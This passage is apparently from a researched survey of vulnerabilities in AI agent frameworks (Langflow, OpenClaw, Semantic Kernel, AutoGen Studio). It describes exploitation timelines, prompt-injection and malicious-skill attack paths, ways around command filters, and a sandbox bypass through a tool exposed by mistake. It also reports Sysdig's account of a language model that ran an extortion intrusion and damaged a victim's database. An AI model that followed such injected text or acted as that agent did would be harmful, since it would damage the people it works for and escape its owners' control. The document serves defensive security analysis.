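A flow that answers customers' questions might call a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, search a company database and store files in a cloud account. Each connection needs a key, which Langflow keeps where its program can read it. An intruder who can run code on the server can therefore usually collect the keys and use them elsewhere, for instance to copy the database or run up charges on the victim's account with the model provider.

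One weak flow can also put the others at risk. According to Langflow's *Security* documentation page, developers can by design run any Python code with full access to the server process, its files and its network. Langflow does not isolate users who share a process, and the page tells operators to do it themselves.

Many owners make their Langflow servers easy to reach by putting them on the internet so that outsiders can chat with a flow through a shared link. Sunkavally (2025), in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, cites a count of more than 500 exposed servers in April 2025. Sysdig, a security company that monitors cloud systems, adds in *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) that data science teams run many of the servers and may install patches more slowly than the teams responsible for a company's main systems.

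### Two flaws and two narrow fixes

Sunkavally's company, Horizon3.ai, reported the first of the two main flaws, CVE-2025-3248, in February 2025. Langflow had an entry point that checked code for new components, and the check could execute some of that code. The entry point did not require a login, so anyone who could reach the server could run programs on it. Langflow 1.3.0, released on 31 March 2025, added a login requirement.

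The requirement blocked anonymous access to that entry point, but logged-in users could still run any code, without a sandbox. Sunkavally could not see why Langflow distinguished administrators from ordinary users when both could do this.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-33017, was in the feature for sharing flows with the public. Langflow let developers test unsaved changes to a flow by sending a new definition of it, including Python code, with the request to run it. The public entry point also accepted these definitions, so a visitor who was supposed to be chatting with a stored flow could send a different one, and the server would run its code.

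A login check could not fix this because the public feature is meant for people without accounts, as the researcher who reported the flaw explains in HackerNoon. OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), a copy of the advisory, recommends that public flows run only the definition stored on the server.

| | CVE-2025-3248 | CVE-2026-33017 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the entry point | Checking a developer's code | Running a shared flow |
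| Assumption that failed | Only developers would send code | Visitors would run only the stored flow |
| Fix | Login requirement | Visitors can no longer supply the flow's definition |
| Fixed version | 1.3.0 | 1.9.0 |
| Code execution without a sandbox after the fix | Still available to logged-in users | Still available to logged-in users |
| Added to the KEV catalog | 5 May 2025 | 25 March 2026 |

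The advisory for the second flaw confirms that the first fix only added authentication to one entry point. The later fix suited its problem better because it took away an ability that visitors never needed. But neither fix removed the sink, so each new path to it needs its own protection.

A later OSV entry, *CVE-2026-48519*, describes code execution through the same public feature in versions before 1.9.2, which suggests that 1.9.0 had not fully fixed the problem. Langflow 1.9 also introduced an optional setting that blocks custom code, but IBM later reported that the setting did not check some fields that could contain code. The fix added checks for those fields. In another bulletin, IBM described a newer public entry point that lacked a safeguard the older ones had.

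Vulnerability databases classify CVE-2025-3248 differently. The KEV catalog lists it as missing authentication (CWE-306), while GCVE's *GHSA-rvqx-wpfh-mfx7* lists it as code injection (CWE-94). Someone who saw it only as missing authentication would consider it fixed once the login check was in place. Classifying it as code injection gives a reason to look for other routes by which untrusted code could reach the same operation, which is how a researcher found CVE-2026-33017.

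### The first 48 hours

GitHub published the advisory for CVE-2026-33017 in its advisory database on 17 March 2026 at 20:05 UTC. Within hours, Sysdig set up vulnerable Langflow servers across several cloud providers and regions as decoys to attract and record attacks. The first attempted attack came at 16:04 the next day, about 20 hours after the advisory.

In the 48 hours after publication, Sysdig saw attempts from six source addresses. Four sent the same automated test within 35 minutes of each other, and Sysdig thinks a single operator was probably behind them. The other two sent the data they collected to the same server, so they may also have shared an operator.

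The automated tests only checked whether a server was vulnerable. The later visitors looked around the system, searched for passwords, keys, configuration files and databases, and in one case tried to install further software.

OSV's copy of the advisory, last modified eleven minutes after publication, contains a worked demonstration, so the attackers had more help than Sysdig implies when it stresses that no public exploit code existed at the time. Sysdig's claim is true only in the narrower sense that nobody had published a separate exploit on GitHub. SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list* quotes a security executive who took the reported lack of exploit code as a sign that disclosure and exploitation are "converging into a single event".

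*depthfirst Finds Unauthenticated RCE in Langflow* (Levin, 2026) had already described the flaw publicly on 10 February, five weeks earlier, and HackerNoon dates the project's own advisory to 16 March. The 20 hours are therefore the time between one particular notice and the first attack that Sysdig saw. Other attackers may have started sooner on servers that Sysdig was not watching.

### A deadline before the fix

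CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog on 25 March and gave US federal agencies until 8 April to deal with it. The deadline applied only to those agencies, though CISA encouraged everyone else to treat it as a benchmark, according to Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns*.

Anyone who tried to comply by updating to version 1.8.2 remained vulnerable. Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, tested that version on 26 March and found that the attack still worked, although Langflow's release notes, the US National Vulnerability Database and GitHub's advisory database all indicated that it was safe. The maintainers confirmed that the fix would come in 1.9.0, which had not yet been officially released. Engelberg and Ouzan recommended a development build in the meantime.

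Langflow (2026) announced version 1.9 on 13 April, five days after CISA's deadline and 26 days after the first recorded attack. Until then, operators who did not want to run a development build could restrict access to the server or switch it off. CISA had told agencies to stop using the product if no mitigation was available.

The wrong version number persisted in one database entry. GCVE's *Langflow has Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026) reproduces the National Vulnerability Database's entry, whose description correctly lists every version before 1.9.0 as vulnerable. In November 2026, though, the entry's field for automatic scanners still listed only versions before 1.8.2. A scanner that relied on this field would have missed a vulnerable server running 1.8.2.

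### What decoys can and cannot show

A decoy has no legitimate visitors, so an attempt to run code on it is almost certainly an attack or a security test. It can show when attempts begin, which flaw the visitor uses and what the visitor looks for, but not how many real companies lost anything. The keys on a decoy open nothing of value, and because its owners left it vulnerable on purpose, it doesn't show how well real owners protect their servers.

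Decoys are also much better at detecting broad scans than targeted attacks. Suppose 20 of 1,000 exposed servers are decoys. An attacker who tries 200 servers at random will hit at least one decoy about 99% of the time, compared with about 6% for an attacker who tries three. One targeting a particular company will probably never touch a decoy. Sysdig's early visitors were mostly scanning widely, so owners of real servers had good reason to assume that their servers were being scanned too.

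Counts of attempts are harder to interpret, because a single operator with a script can produce many of them. *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, reports more than 15,000 successful attempts through three Langflow flaws on decoys belonging to their company, VulnCheck. *Understanding Langflow CVE-2026-55255* (Clark, 2026) describes an operator in June 2026 whose script tried about five times, without success, to install a second program from a server that was not responding.

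Clark also reports about 7,000 servers under attack through CVE-2026-33017 but doesn't explain how they were counted. Reiter and colleagues found only hundreds of vulnerable servers still online in August. Updates and shutdowns may explain some of the difference, but neither figure is a count of victims.

VulnCheck's decoys give a fairly clear picture of the intruders' motives. Over several weeks, one intruder installed software to collect passwords and keys. Another first got in on 22 April 2026 through CVE-2025-3248, more than a year after Langflow had fixed it. That intruder used the decoy to mine cryptocurrency and then began scanning for more targets. Clark likewise thinks the operator in June was opportunistic and after money.

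### From demonstration to confirmed harm

Evidence about a flaw comes in three grades. A laboratory demonstration shows that an attack can work. The researcher who reported CVE-2026-33017 ran code on a test copy of Langflow in all six tries, and Aim's work on EchoLeak was also a laboratory demonstration. Observed attempts show that somebody outside the laboratory wants to use the flaw and knows how. Confirmed harm requires a real victim and a verified loss.

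Most of the evidence on Langflow is in the middle grade. The strongest candidate for confirmed harm is a case Sysdig calls JADEPUFFER. An operator entered an exposed Langflow server through CVE-2025-3248, then reached the victim's production database and damaged it in an extortion attempt. Sysdig believes a language model ran the whole operation and calls it the first documented case of its kind.

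AI Incident Database's *Langflow* is more cautious, attributing the account to Sysdig and describing the victim's systems as "allegedly" damaged beyond recovery. The report of harm is credible, but it has not been independently confirmed, since the victim is unnamed and Sysdig is the only source. The claim about the language model matters less for judging Langflow, because the attack began with an old flaw that any attacker could have used.

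### Langflow in the KEV catalog

By August 2026 CISA had listed six Langflow flaws as exploited. Reiter and colleagues compare CISA's dates with those in VulnCheck's own catalog.

| Flaw | What went wrong | Added by VulnCheck | Added by CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | No login required to submit code | 12 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | Inadequate check on where a request came from | 23 January 2026 | 21 May 2026 |
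| CVE-2026-0770 | Use of functions from an untrusted source | 14 February 2026 | 21 July 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Visitors could supply a flow's code | 19 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 |
| CVE-2026-55255 | No check on who owned a flow | 26 June 2026 | 7 July 2026 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Outsiders could inject code | 4 August 2026 | 4 August 2026 |

VulnCheck listed as exploited six more Langflow flaws that were not in CISA's catalog at the time. A company that patched only what CISA had listed would have left those six open, and would have waited more than five months to act on CVE-2026-0770. VulnCheck sells this kind of information, so it benefits from the comparison, but its decoys recorded successful attacks through two of the six. The table covers only Langflow, not all the agent software in CISA's catalog.

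A KEV entry is evidence that a flaw has been exploited, but it doesn't show that the damage was widespread. CVE-2026-55255 let a logged-in user run another user's flow. The first known exploitation that Clark reported consisted of two requests from one operator, who spent far more effort on CVE-2026-33017. CISA listed CVE-2026-55255 eleven days after that report and may have had other evidence. Sysdig gives its severity as 9.9, higher than the 9.3 for CVE-2026-33017, which attackers had already exploited thousands of times. On a server with a single owner, CVE-2026-33017 gave attackers everything CVE-2026-55255 could, and they didn't need an account to use it.

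### How much an advisory should reveal

Operators need advisories to learn which feature is vulnerable, which versions and settings expose it, and what to do until a fix arrives. Attackers read the same advisories, and for a flaw as simple as CVE-2026-33017, a skilled attacker can learn where to look from those details alone.

The main argument for withholding details is that defenders need time. Sysdig reports that organisations take a median of about 20 days to install a patch, but the first attack here came within one day. Langflow asks researchers not to disclose flaws until the project has assessed and resolved them. Leaving out the worked demonstration might have slowed less skilled attackers, and any delay would have helped in March 2026 because there was no official release to install.

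Defenders get no warning, however, when a flaw is kept secret. Langflow's maintainers at first closed the report on CVE-2026-33017 without publishing an advisory. The researcher objected that without a CVE number, users would get no automatic alerts and dependent projects could not track the flaw, and the maintainers agreed to publish. Langflow's source code is public, and the maintainers had merged a fix a week before the advisory, so attackers could have studied the change while most users did not know about it.

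Published detail also lets outsiders check a vendor's claims. Engelberg and Ouzan used the public demonstration to show that version 1.8.2 was still vulnerable. And waiting to publish can be pointless if a maintainer does not respond. The Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Langflow eval_custom_component_code Eval Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) went public almost six months after the first report, with no fix available.

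Sunkavally took a middle course with CVE-2025-3248. Langflow released the fix on 31 March 2025, the CVE record followed a week later, and Horizon3.ai published the full details on 9 April, after a third party had released an exploit. Users therefore had nine days to update before Horizon3.ai published the details. For CVE-2026-33017, the same approach would have meant naming the affected feature and publishing a workaround at once, but withholding the demonstration until 1.9.0 was ready. Engelberg and Ouzan's test would then have required private access to the demonstration, which is a real drawback, but a smaller one than giving every reader a working example 27 days before the fix.

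## Early 2026: what 470 OpenClaw advisories show

Langflow's worst flaws gave outsiders several ways to reach one operation that ran code. OpenClaw, another popular open-source project, has had hundreds of flaws in almost every part, so it is a useful example of how mistakes in separate components add up.

OpenClaw is a personal agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes requests through messaging apps. It can run commands on the computer. It can also browse the web, schedule appointments, shop, read and write files, and send email, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026). Its founder, Peter Steinberger, released it as Clawdbot in November 2025. After a trademark dispute, it became Moltbot in January 2026 and OpenClaw on 29 January. By then it had gained more than 85,000 GitHub stars in about a week.

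Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu of Texas A&M University put the total above 200,000 within weeks of the last name change (*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, 2026). They point out that the project received this attention before it had a mature process for handling vulnerability reports.

### How a message becomes an action

Suppose the owner is travelling and sends a Telegram message asking how much free space is left on the computer at home.

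1. The channel adapter for Telegram receives the message, checks that the sender is on the owner's list of permitted people, and passes it on. OpenClaw has adapters for 15 messaging platforms.
2. The gateway, a central server, authenticates the programs that connect to it and places the message in a queue for the agent.
3. The agent runtime combines the message with the earlier conversation, standing instructions and the text of any installed skills, and sends everything to a language model. The model replies with a tool call, in this case a command that reports free disk space. The runtime handles some tools itself, such as fetching a web page, but it sends commands back through the gateway.
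4. The local execution process on the owner's computer compares the command with the owner's policy, looks up whether it has any approval it needs, and runs it. The command runs either in a container or directly on the computer with full access to the files.

The answer returns by the same route. Along the way, four pieces of software have made separate decisions about whom or what to trust.

### The count

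Suwansathit and colleagues examined 470 OpenClaw advisories that researchers filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026, and sorted them by the component where the vulnerable operation takes place. The advisories arrived in three waves: 73 from a coordinated audit up to 16 February, 150 more by the end of February, and 247 in March and the first half of April.

| Component | Its job | Advisories | Share |
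|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Authenticates and connects the other parts | 121 | 25.7% |
| Message channels | Receive messages and check senders | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | Decides which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | Turns the model's tool calls into actions | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | Keeps commands away from the rest of the computer | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plug-ins and skills | Add tools and instructions from other authors | 28 | 6.0% |
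| The model's context | Holds everything the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Others | Operating system (3), model provider (2), messages between agents (1) | 6 | 1.3% |

The gateway also had the largest number of severe flaws, with seven rated critical and 47 rated high. Every other component relies on it to verify connections, so an intruder who controls the gateway can reach all of them.

A second classification divides an attack into six stages: getting hostile material into the system, manipulating the model's context, executing actions, obtaining credentials, gaining privileges and doing damage. Suwansathit and colleagues took five of these from ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and added context manipulation because conventional software has no equivalent. They marked the stages at which an attacker could use each component but did not count advisories by stage. For their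 detailed analysis, they compared code before and after selected fixes, mostly using a February snapshot of 190 advisories.

### Why so few advisories concern the model's context

Only 11 of the 470 advisories fall under the model's context, although research has focused mainly on hostile text. This low count does not mean that hostile text is a small part of the danger.

OpenClaw's reporting rules are one reason. According to the copy in Docs.rs' *moe-reference 1.3.5*, a valid report has to show that an attacker can cross one of the project's documented trust boundaries. Prompt injection is first on the list of common reports that maintainers usually close without changing code. The policy is defensible because there may be no faulty line to correct, but it keeps many successful injections out of the count.

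Sorting by component also hides how hostile text can help an attacker exploit other flaws. If a web page leads the model to make a tool call that exploits a bug in the gateway, the advisory counts under the gateway. The 11 advisories under the model's context include cases where the framework put outside information, such as Slack channel details, into the prompt even though somebody could have written it as an instruction.

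The shares also depend on who is looking for bugs. The command policy's share of advisories fell from 24.2% in the February snapshot to 16.4% in April. Its count rose from 46 to 77, but researchers found even more in other parts of OpenClaw. AISLE, a company with an AI system that finds bugs, describes itself as the largest source of OpenClaw disclosures, and another company's software might have found a different mix.

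Most reports did not become published advisories. In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post on the OpenClaw website, Steinberger writes that the project had received 1,309 reports by 30 April. Maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports labelled critical, they published 14. Many of the rejected reports objected that the agent could run commands, which it is built to do. Steinberger blames the invalid reports on the prestige of finding a flaw in such a well-known project. He has an interest in making the reports look bad, but his own maintainers accepted the ones that were published.

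The table is therefore a poor guide to how attacks begin. It is better evidence that OpenClaw had many ordinary, fixable bugs outside the model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, argue that neither a well-behaved model nor a vetted skill makes up for such bugs. Even a harmless skill can go through a loader that runs part of it before checking permissions.

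### Moderate flaws that combined into a severe one

An outsider could combine three flaws in the gateway and the local execution process, each rated moderate or high, to run programs on the owner's computer. Suwansathit and colleagues worked this out by analyzing the code fixes, not from a record of an attack.

Each flaw came from an assumption that looked reasonable within its own part of the software. The gateway was written as if callers could be trusted to choose where it connected, the tools as if every address they received was safe, and the command handler as if permission to run commands included permission to change the rules governing them. The project has fixed all three by restricting the addresses and removing control of the rules from the route that agents use.

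Severity scores are a poor warning of such combinations, because each score rates one flaw by itself. A maintainer who works through a list from the top might leave all three for later. Checking the combinations by hand is hopeless at this scale. Among 470 flaws there are

$$\binom{470}{2} = 110{,}215 \text{ pairs} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \binom{470}{3} \approx 17 \text{ million triples.}$$

Nearly all of these are harmless, because most flaws are unrelated or one was fixed before the next was introduced. But a reviewer has to follow data across components to find the exceptions. Endor Labs, a security company that reported six OpenClaw flaws in February, reached the same conclusion and advises tracing the complete path from source to sink, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities*.

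The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors* describes another combination of flaws, which the security company Cyera named Claw Chain. According to Cyera, every step of the attack looks like normal agent behaviour to conventional security software.

### Filters that read a command's text

Before OpenClaw runs a command, its command policy compares the text with a list of permitted commands. OpenClaw then passes the text to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The shell has its own grammar and may change the text before running anything. The result also depends on the computer's settings and installed programs.

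Let $c$ be the text of a command, $e$ the state of the computer, and $S(c, e)$ what the shell actually does. A filter $F$ is sound only if

$$F(c) = \text{allow} \;\Rightarrow\; S(c, e) \text{ is permitted, for every possible } e.$$

The filter receives only $c$, so to satisfy the condition it must either predict the shell's behaviour on every computer where the agent may run or reject every command it cannot fully analyse.

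OpenClaw's developers fixed three flaws of this kind between 22 and 24 February 2026, treating them as separate bugs and fixing each in its own change. Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three to the same premise, that software can identify a command from its text. One fix needed a new module because the original design could not represent the case. Each fix made the filter account for more of the shell's behavior, but the shell still had other features that the filter did not model.

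Suwansathit and colleagues suggest starting approved programs directly instead of through the shell, since a longer list of dangerous commands would not solve the problem. The program's name and each argument are passed as separate values, so no later step reinterprets the text, as with a parameterised query. This makes the agent somewhat less convenient, because developers use the shell to combine programs in a single line. The policy must still cover both the program and its arguments, since a permitted program can have harmful options.

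*GuardFall* (Ben Simon, 2026), a survey for the security company Adversa AI, examined 11 open-source agents other than OpenClaw and found that 10 were exposed to the same weakness. Those 10 had roughly 548,000 GitHub stars in total, according to *GuardFall Flaw Hits 10 of 11 Popular Open-Source AI Agents* (Paganini, 2026).

Of the ten agents that Ben Simon found vulnerable, three had a filter that failed, two had a better filter that stopped only some of the attempts, and five had no filter or relied on a sandbox that users could switch off. Only the coding agent Continue blocked everything in the test. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) attributes this to an evaluation with several components instead of simple text matching. A filter can therefore be much better than the usual kind, but passing one set of tests does not prove that it meets the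 condition above.

Ben Simon thinks the filters do harm by making teams feel safe enough to skip human checks. The filters can still catch a model's mistakes, such as an attempt to delete the wrong folder, because those commands aren't disguised. A team that uses a filter against a deliberate attacker also needs another safeguard to limit the damage if the filter fails.

### A skill that the command policy never saw

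In February 2026 a user reported a malicious skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, that was presented as a way to look up financial data. Its text listed a helper program that the user had to install first, which was malware, and the agent could pass this on as ordinary advice. Users who followed the advice ran the malware themselves, so OpenClaw's command policy did not check it.

The skill exploited OpenClaw's design rather than a programming error. OpenClaw loaded the text of every installed skill into the model's context with the same standing as the owner's instructions. This design assumed that the owner had chosen the skill and agreed with its contents. Nothing in the context marked the skill's text as written by a stranger. Zhang and colleagues cite a count of more than 300 malicious skills on registries such as ClawHub.

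Suwansathit and colleagues recommend that reviewers examine skills before publication, that the registry sign them so an agent can detect altered copies, and that the framework label third-party text in the model's context. A signature, like a pin on a tool's code, would not have helped here because the skill was malicious from the start. A reviewer could have caught it. A label might have made the model more cautious, but labels do not reliably change what models do.

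ClawHub now scans skills. ClawHub's *Audit OpenClaw Security* (2026), a report from 1 May, shows that the scanner reads a skill's text, settings and files but does not run the skill. Such a scan can miss malware that a skill only links to. The scanner also raises false alarms. OpenClaw says the team closed more than 700 moderation issues in a month, and around 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged.

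### Scattered checks and a single policy point

The message channels show why fixing one bug at a time has been slow. In the February snapshot, 13 of the 35 channel advisories described the same error: an adapter recognised permitted people by a name that users can change instead of the account's permanent identifier. Different developers had written the adapters for Telegram, Discord, Google Chat and others, and each had picked the readable name.

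The fixes were simple. For Telegram, the developers removed matching by username and supplied a repair tool that converts existing lists to permanent numeric IDs. An automated test had checked that usernames worked, and the developers reversed it to check that they don't. These changes did not protect the next adapter, whose author would face the same choice between usernames and permanent IDs.

Suppose each of the 15 adapters has a 95% chance of getting such a check right, independently of the others. The chance that all 15 are right is

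$$0.95^{15} \approx 46\%.$$

With one shared check, the chance is 95%, and a correction reaches all 15 adapters at once. But a mistake in the shared check also affects all 15, so the check should be tested far more than any one adapter would be.

Suwansathit and colleagues want to extend this idea to the whole system. Every request for a sensitive action would pass through one policy point, which would apply Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation to an agent. It would check where the request came from (the owner, an agent or another session), the command and its arguments. In the three-flaw combination, no component had all this information. A single policy point could have stopped a tool call from changing the rules for commands, whichever route the call had taken.

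The proposal depends on reliable records of origin. OpenClaw took a step in this direction when it fixed a flaw that made messages from an agent in one session look like user messages in another. The fix attaches a record of the true source to each message.

Records of this kind work well for whole messages, but they cannot show which text in a mixed context caused a tool call. A policy point could treat every such call as untrusted, but this would block some legitimate work. It also would not have stopped the attack through the financial skill, because the victims ran the malware themselves. Suwansathit and colleagues have not built or tested such a system, so it is unknown how much it would slow agents down or which features would be lost.

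### ClawAudit: searching the source code for similar flaws

If the same mistakes recur, software might be able to find them before an attacker does. Zhang and colleagues at the University at Buffalo built ClawAudit to test this. It adds rules to Semgrep and CodeQL, two widely used programs that search source code for risky patterns without running it. A typical rule flags a function that performs a sensitive operation, such as opening a file, but contains none of the usual safety checks.

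The researchers began with the 602 advisories that OpenClaw had published by 15 May 2026. They dropped 130 because they could not recover the code change that fixed the flaw, and 26 because the affected files contained no code the tools could scan, which left 446. They used the 229 from before 1 April to write 47 rules for Semgrep and 30 queries for CodeQL, and kept the 217 later ones for a single test at the end. Splitting by date imitates real use, in which developers write rules from old flaws to catch new ones.

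The main measure is recall:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{known flaws that the tool detects}}{\text{all known flaws in the test}}$$

| | Semgrep | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| Rules or queries added | 47 | 30 |
| Recall on the 217 test advisories, standard rules only | 21.7% | 13.8% |
| Recall with ClawAudit added | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Warnings on OpenClaw's code of 5 June 2026 | 3,473 | 3,756 |
| Correct warnings in a sample of 25 | 3 | 3 |

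The standard rules did badly because they were written for conventional web applications, which do not load skills or build prompts. ClawAudit's recall on the test set was within four percentage points of its recall on the older advisories, so its rules were not merely fitted to the older ones.

The recall figures somewhat overstate how many flaws the tools detect. A flaw counts as detected if the tool gives any warning in any file that the fix later changed, even if the warning concerns something else. Broad rules that produce thousands of warnings will sometimes flag one of these files without finding the flaw.

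The false alarms are a more serious obstacle. Only 12% of the sampled warnings were correct, meaning that the code matched the pattern, whether or not anyone could exploit it. At ten minutes each, checking Semgrep's 3,473 warnings would take a developer about 579 hours, or more than 14 working weeks. The rate of correct warnings may be even lower across the full set, because the researchers spread their sample across the different rules, and the rules that produced the most warnings yielded no correct ones. All six correct warnings came from narrow rules, so a project could start with those rules.

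Static analysis tools search for patterns in code, so they often miss a gap in a list of forbidden commands, because the incomplete list looks just like a complete one. Even with ClawAudit, Semgrep detected 37.5% of such flaws and CodeQL 50%, while both detected 86.7% of flaws that let a program follow a file link out of its permitted folder. Finding a missing entry requires knowing what the developers meant to forbid. Text-based command filters fail in use for the same reason, so static analysis is a weak way to repair them.

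### How OpenClaw has changed since

Publication of advisories has slowed since the second half of February, when it averaged about 12 a day. The total rose from 470 in mid-April to 535 at the end of that month and 602 in mid-May, which implies four or five a day.

OpenClaw's maintainers have moved functions out of the core program into plug-ins, so a typical installation has less code to attack. A second employee now works on releases alongside Steinberger, and several tools, including Semgrep and CodeQL, check changes before the maintainers accept them. The project has also moved closer to a single policy point. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes the gateway as the trusted part that holds the policy, approvals and credentials. By default, the gateway accepts connections only from the same computer. According to OpenClaw's documentation, an optional policy plug-in checks whether an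 installation still follows written rules, such as a ban on certain channels.

Even so, faults between components have continued. NixOS, which tracks vulnerabilities in the software it distributes, lists a medium-severity flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.6.5 that arose from a mismatch between the gateway and the machine running the command. In September the security firm Trail of Bits completed an audit that confirmed 24 flaws, two of them high in severity and none critical. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), which summarises the project's own post, says the developers have repaired them in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33. Permissions had failed to carry over from one step of a request to the next, and checks had not matched the action that followed. These flaws closely resemble those from the spring. The absence of critical findings is encouraging, though an audit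 and an open stream of reports are too different to compare their numbers directly.

OpenClaw's basic trust model has stayed the same. The OpenClaw security guide assumes one trusted operator for each gateway and advises people who don't trust each other to use separate gateways and credentials. Steinberger argues that much of the recent hardening deals with multi-user threats, which most owners never face. This is true of some flaws, but checking who sent a message also matters to a lone owner if strangers can write to the agent's account.

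Version 2.0, released at the end of August 2026, relies more heavily on the model of a single trusted operator. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it added shared cloud sessions, which let several people work with one agent. Everyone in a session gains access to the same tools, so sharing suits only colleagues who would trust each other with the agent's files and accounts. The release also added a local store for passwords and keys and a new sandbox for untrusted code. *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (ClawBeat, 2026), a summary of an article in The Register, notes that the store does not encrypt its contents on disk and that the sandbox is off until the owner turns it on.

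## May to August 2026: flaws in how frameworks pass on tool calls

Between May and August 2026, researchers and vendors described flaws in how several frameworks turned tool calls into running code. Microsoft's Semantic Kernel treated arguments generated by the model as if a developer had written them. Microsoft's AutoGen Studio accepted connections that appeared to come from the same computer. Products from Amazon, Google and Vercel could run a tool that no model had called. In each case, an attacker could violate the developers' assumption about where a tool call or its arguments came from.

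### Semantic Kernel: a search term that ran as code

Semantic Kernel is an open-source framework for building agents, with more than 27,000 stars on GitHub. Microsoft's security researchers found two critical flaws in it and described them publicly in May 2026, after the developers had fixed both.

CVE-2026-26030 was in a search feature. To demonstrate it, Microsoft built an agent that finds hotels. If a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls a search tool with "Paris" as the city. The framework first filters its records by city, then compares the remaining records with the request by meaning.

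Semantic Kernel built the filter as a line of Python code that contained the model's argument, and then evaluated the line. The model's output ended up being run as code, much as it had in LangChain's calculator three years earlier. This flaw was harder to notice because the model was only supposed to supply a city name, whereas LangChain's was supposed to write code. Anyone who could influence the agent's input could get the model to supply text that ran as code on the machine hosting the agent. The flaw affected agents whose search tool used the framework's in-memory store with the default settings.

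Microsoft had already published an advisory on 10 March, which gave the flaw a severity score of 9.9, listed it as not exploited and judged exploitation unlikely. The advisory describes an attacker sending a search filter to an application that accepts them from users. A developer whose application had no such feature could reasonably have concluded that it was safe. The researchers later explained that the model itself could pass on the hostile text, so an agent could be vulnerable even if its users never saw a search form.

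### Blocklists and allowlists

Semantic Kernel's developers had anticipated attempts to hide code in a filter. Before evaluating one, the framework checked that it was a single expression of the expected kind and searched it for names on a list of dangerous operations. It then ran the filter without access to Python's built-in functions. Microsoft's researchers could still start a program of their choice through a filter.

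The list of dangerous names was a blocklist, which forbids whatever is on it and permits everything else. An allowlist does the reverse. Let $D$ be the set of all dangerous constructs in a programming language, $B$ the blocklist and $A$ the allowlist. The blocklist is safe only if

$$D \subseteq B,$$

so it has to include every dangerous construct. The allowlist needs

$$A \cap D = \varnothing,$$

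which means that nothing on it is dangerous.

To write a safe blocklist, a developer has to know every dangerous construct in the language, including those that become available through libraries or future versions. With an allowlist, the developer only has to examine the items on the list, which for a hotel search might be comparisons, a few logical operators, and plain text and numbers.

Omissions are also easier to notice in an allowlist, because a legitimate search fails and somebody complains, whereas a gap in a blocklist causes no visible problem until an attacker finds it.

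An allowlist can still be unsafe, because constructs that are harmless on their own may be dangerous together. The developer has to consider everything the permitted constructs can express in combination, which is feasible for a dozen constructs but probably not for a whole programming language.

Version 1.39.4 of Semantic Kernel's Python package fixed the flaw, mainly with allowlists. A filter may now contain only certain kinds of expression, call only approved functions, and refer by name to nothing but the record it is checking. As an extra layer, the developers kept a blocklist of attributes that lead into Python's internals.

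The developers have added safeguards, but the framework still evaluates text as code. A search that only has to match a city could instead compare the stored name with the argument directly. That would be safer, but developers could no longer write more complicated filters. Microsoft's advisory also gives the workaround of not using the in-memory store in production.

Installing the update does not reveal whether someone had already used the flaw. Microsoft advises owners to work out when they were running a vulnerable version and search the machine's records from that period for programs the agent had no reason to start. An owner who finds any should replace all the passwords and keys the agent could reach.

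### A file-transfer function exposed by mistake

The other flaw in Semantic Kernel, CVE-2026-25592, defeated a sandbox. A built-in plug-in lets agents run Python code in this sandbox, an isolated environment with its own file system in Microsoft's cloud. Helper functions on the host, the machine where the agent runs, copy files into and out of the sandbox.

Developers were supposed to call these helpers from their own code, but in the .NET version of Semantic Kernel, somebody had accidentally labelled the download function as a tool. The framework therefore offered it to the model, with a description of its arguments. One argument specified where on the host to save the file, and the function accepted any location.

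Hostile text could lead an agent to create a program in the sandbox and save it to a place on the host from which it would later run. Testing the sandbox would not have revealed the problem, because the attack did not depend on a weakness in its isolation, but a review of the tools offered to the model could have. In the terms that Ji and colleagues use for escalation, the mistaken label enlarged the set of actions available to the agent, though no user's task required this.

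Version 1.71.0 of the .NET package removed the label, so the model can no longer call the function. When a developer's code calls it, the function now checks that the file will go into a permitted folder.

Withdrawing the function protects better than checking the folder, because it leaves the attacker no argument to influence. In this case it also removed no intended capability, since the model was never meant to use the function. But an agent whose job includes saving files on the host needs a tool of this kind, so its developer has to rely on the list of folders.

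In both the Python and .NET versions, the upload function accepted any file on the host, including files that held keys, so an attacker could use hostile text to make the agent copy those files into the sandbox. Microsoft added similar protections for uploads, but developers have to turn them on.

Microsoft's researchers blame both flaws on the framework and its tools, not on the model, which turned language into structured tool calls as designed.

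### AutoJack: why "local" does not mean "trusted"

AutoGen Studio is a graphical program for trying out agents built with AutoGen, a framework from Microsoft Research. In June 2026 Microsoft described an attack on it called AutoJack. If an agent opened a hostile web page on a computer running AutoGen Studio, the page could start programs on that computer.

AutoGen Studio runs as a web service on the developer's own machine. One of its jobs is to start local MCP servers, so it has to be able to start programs. Microsoft traces the attack to three weaknesses in how it controlled that ability:

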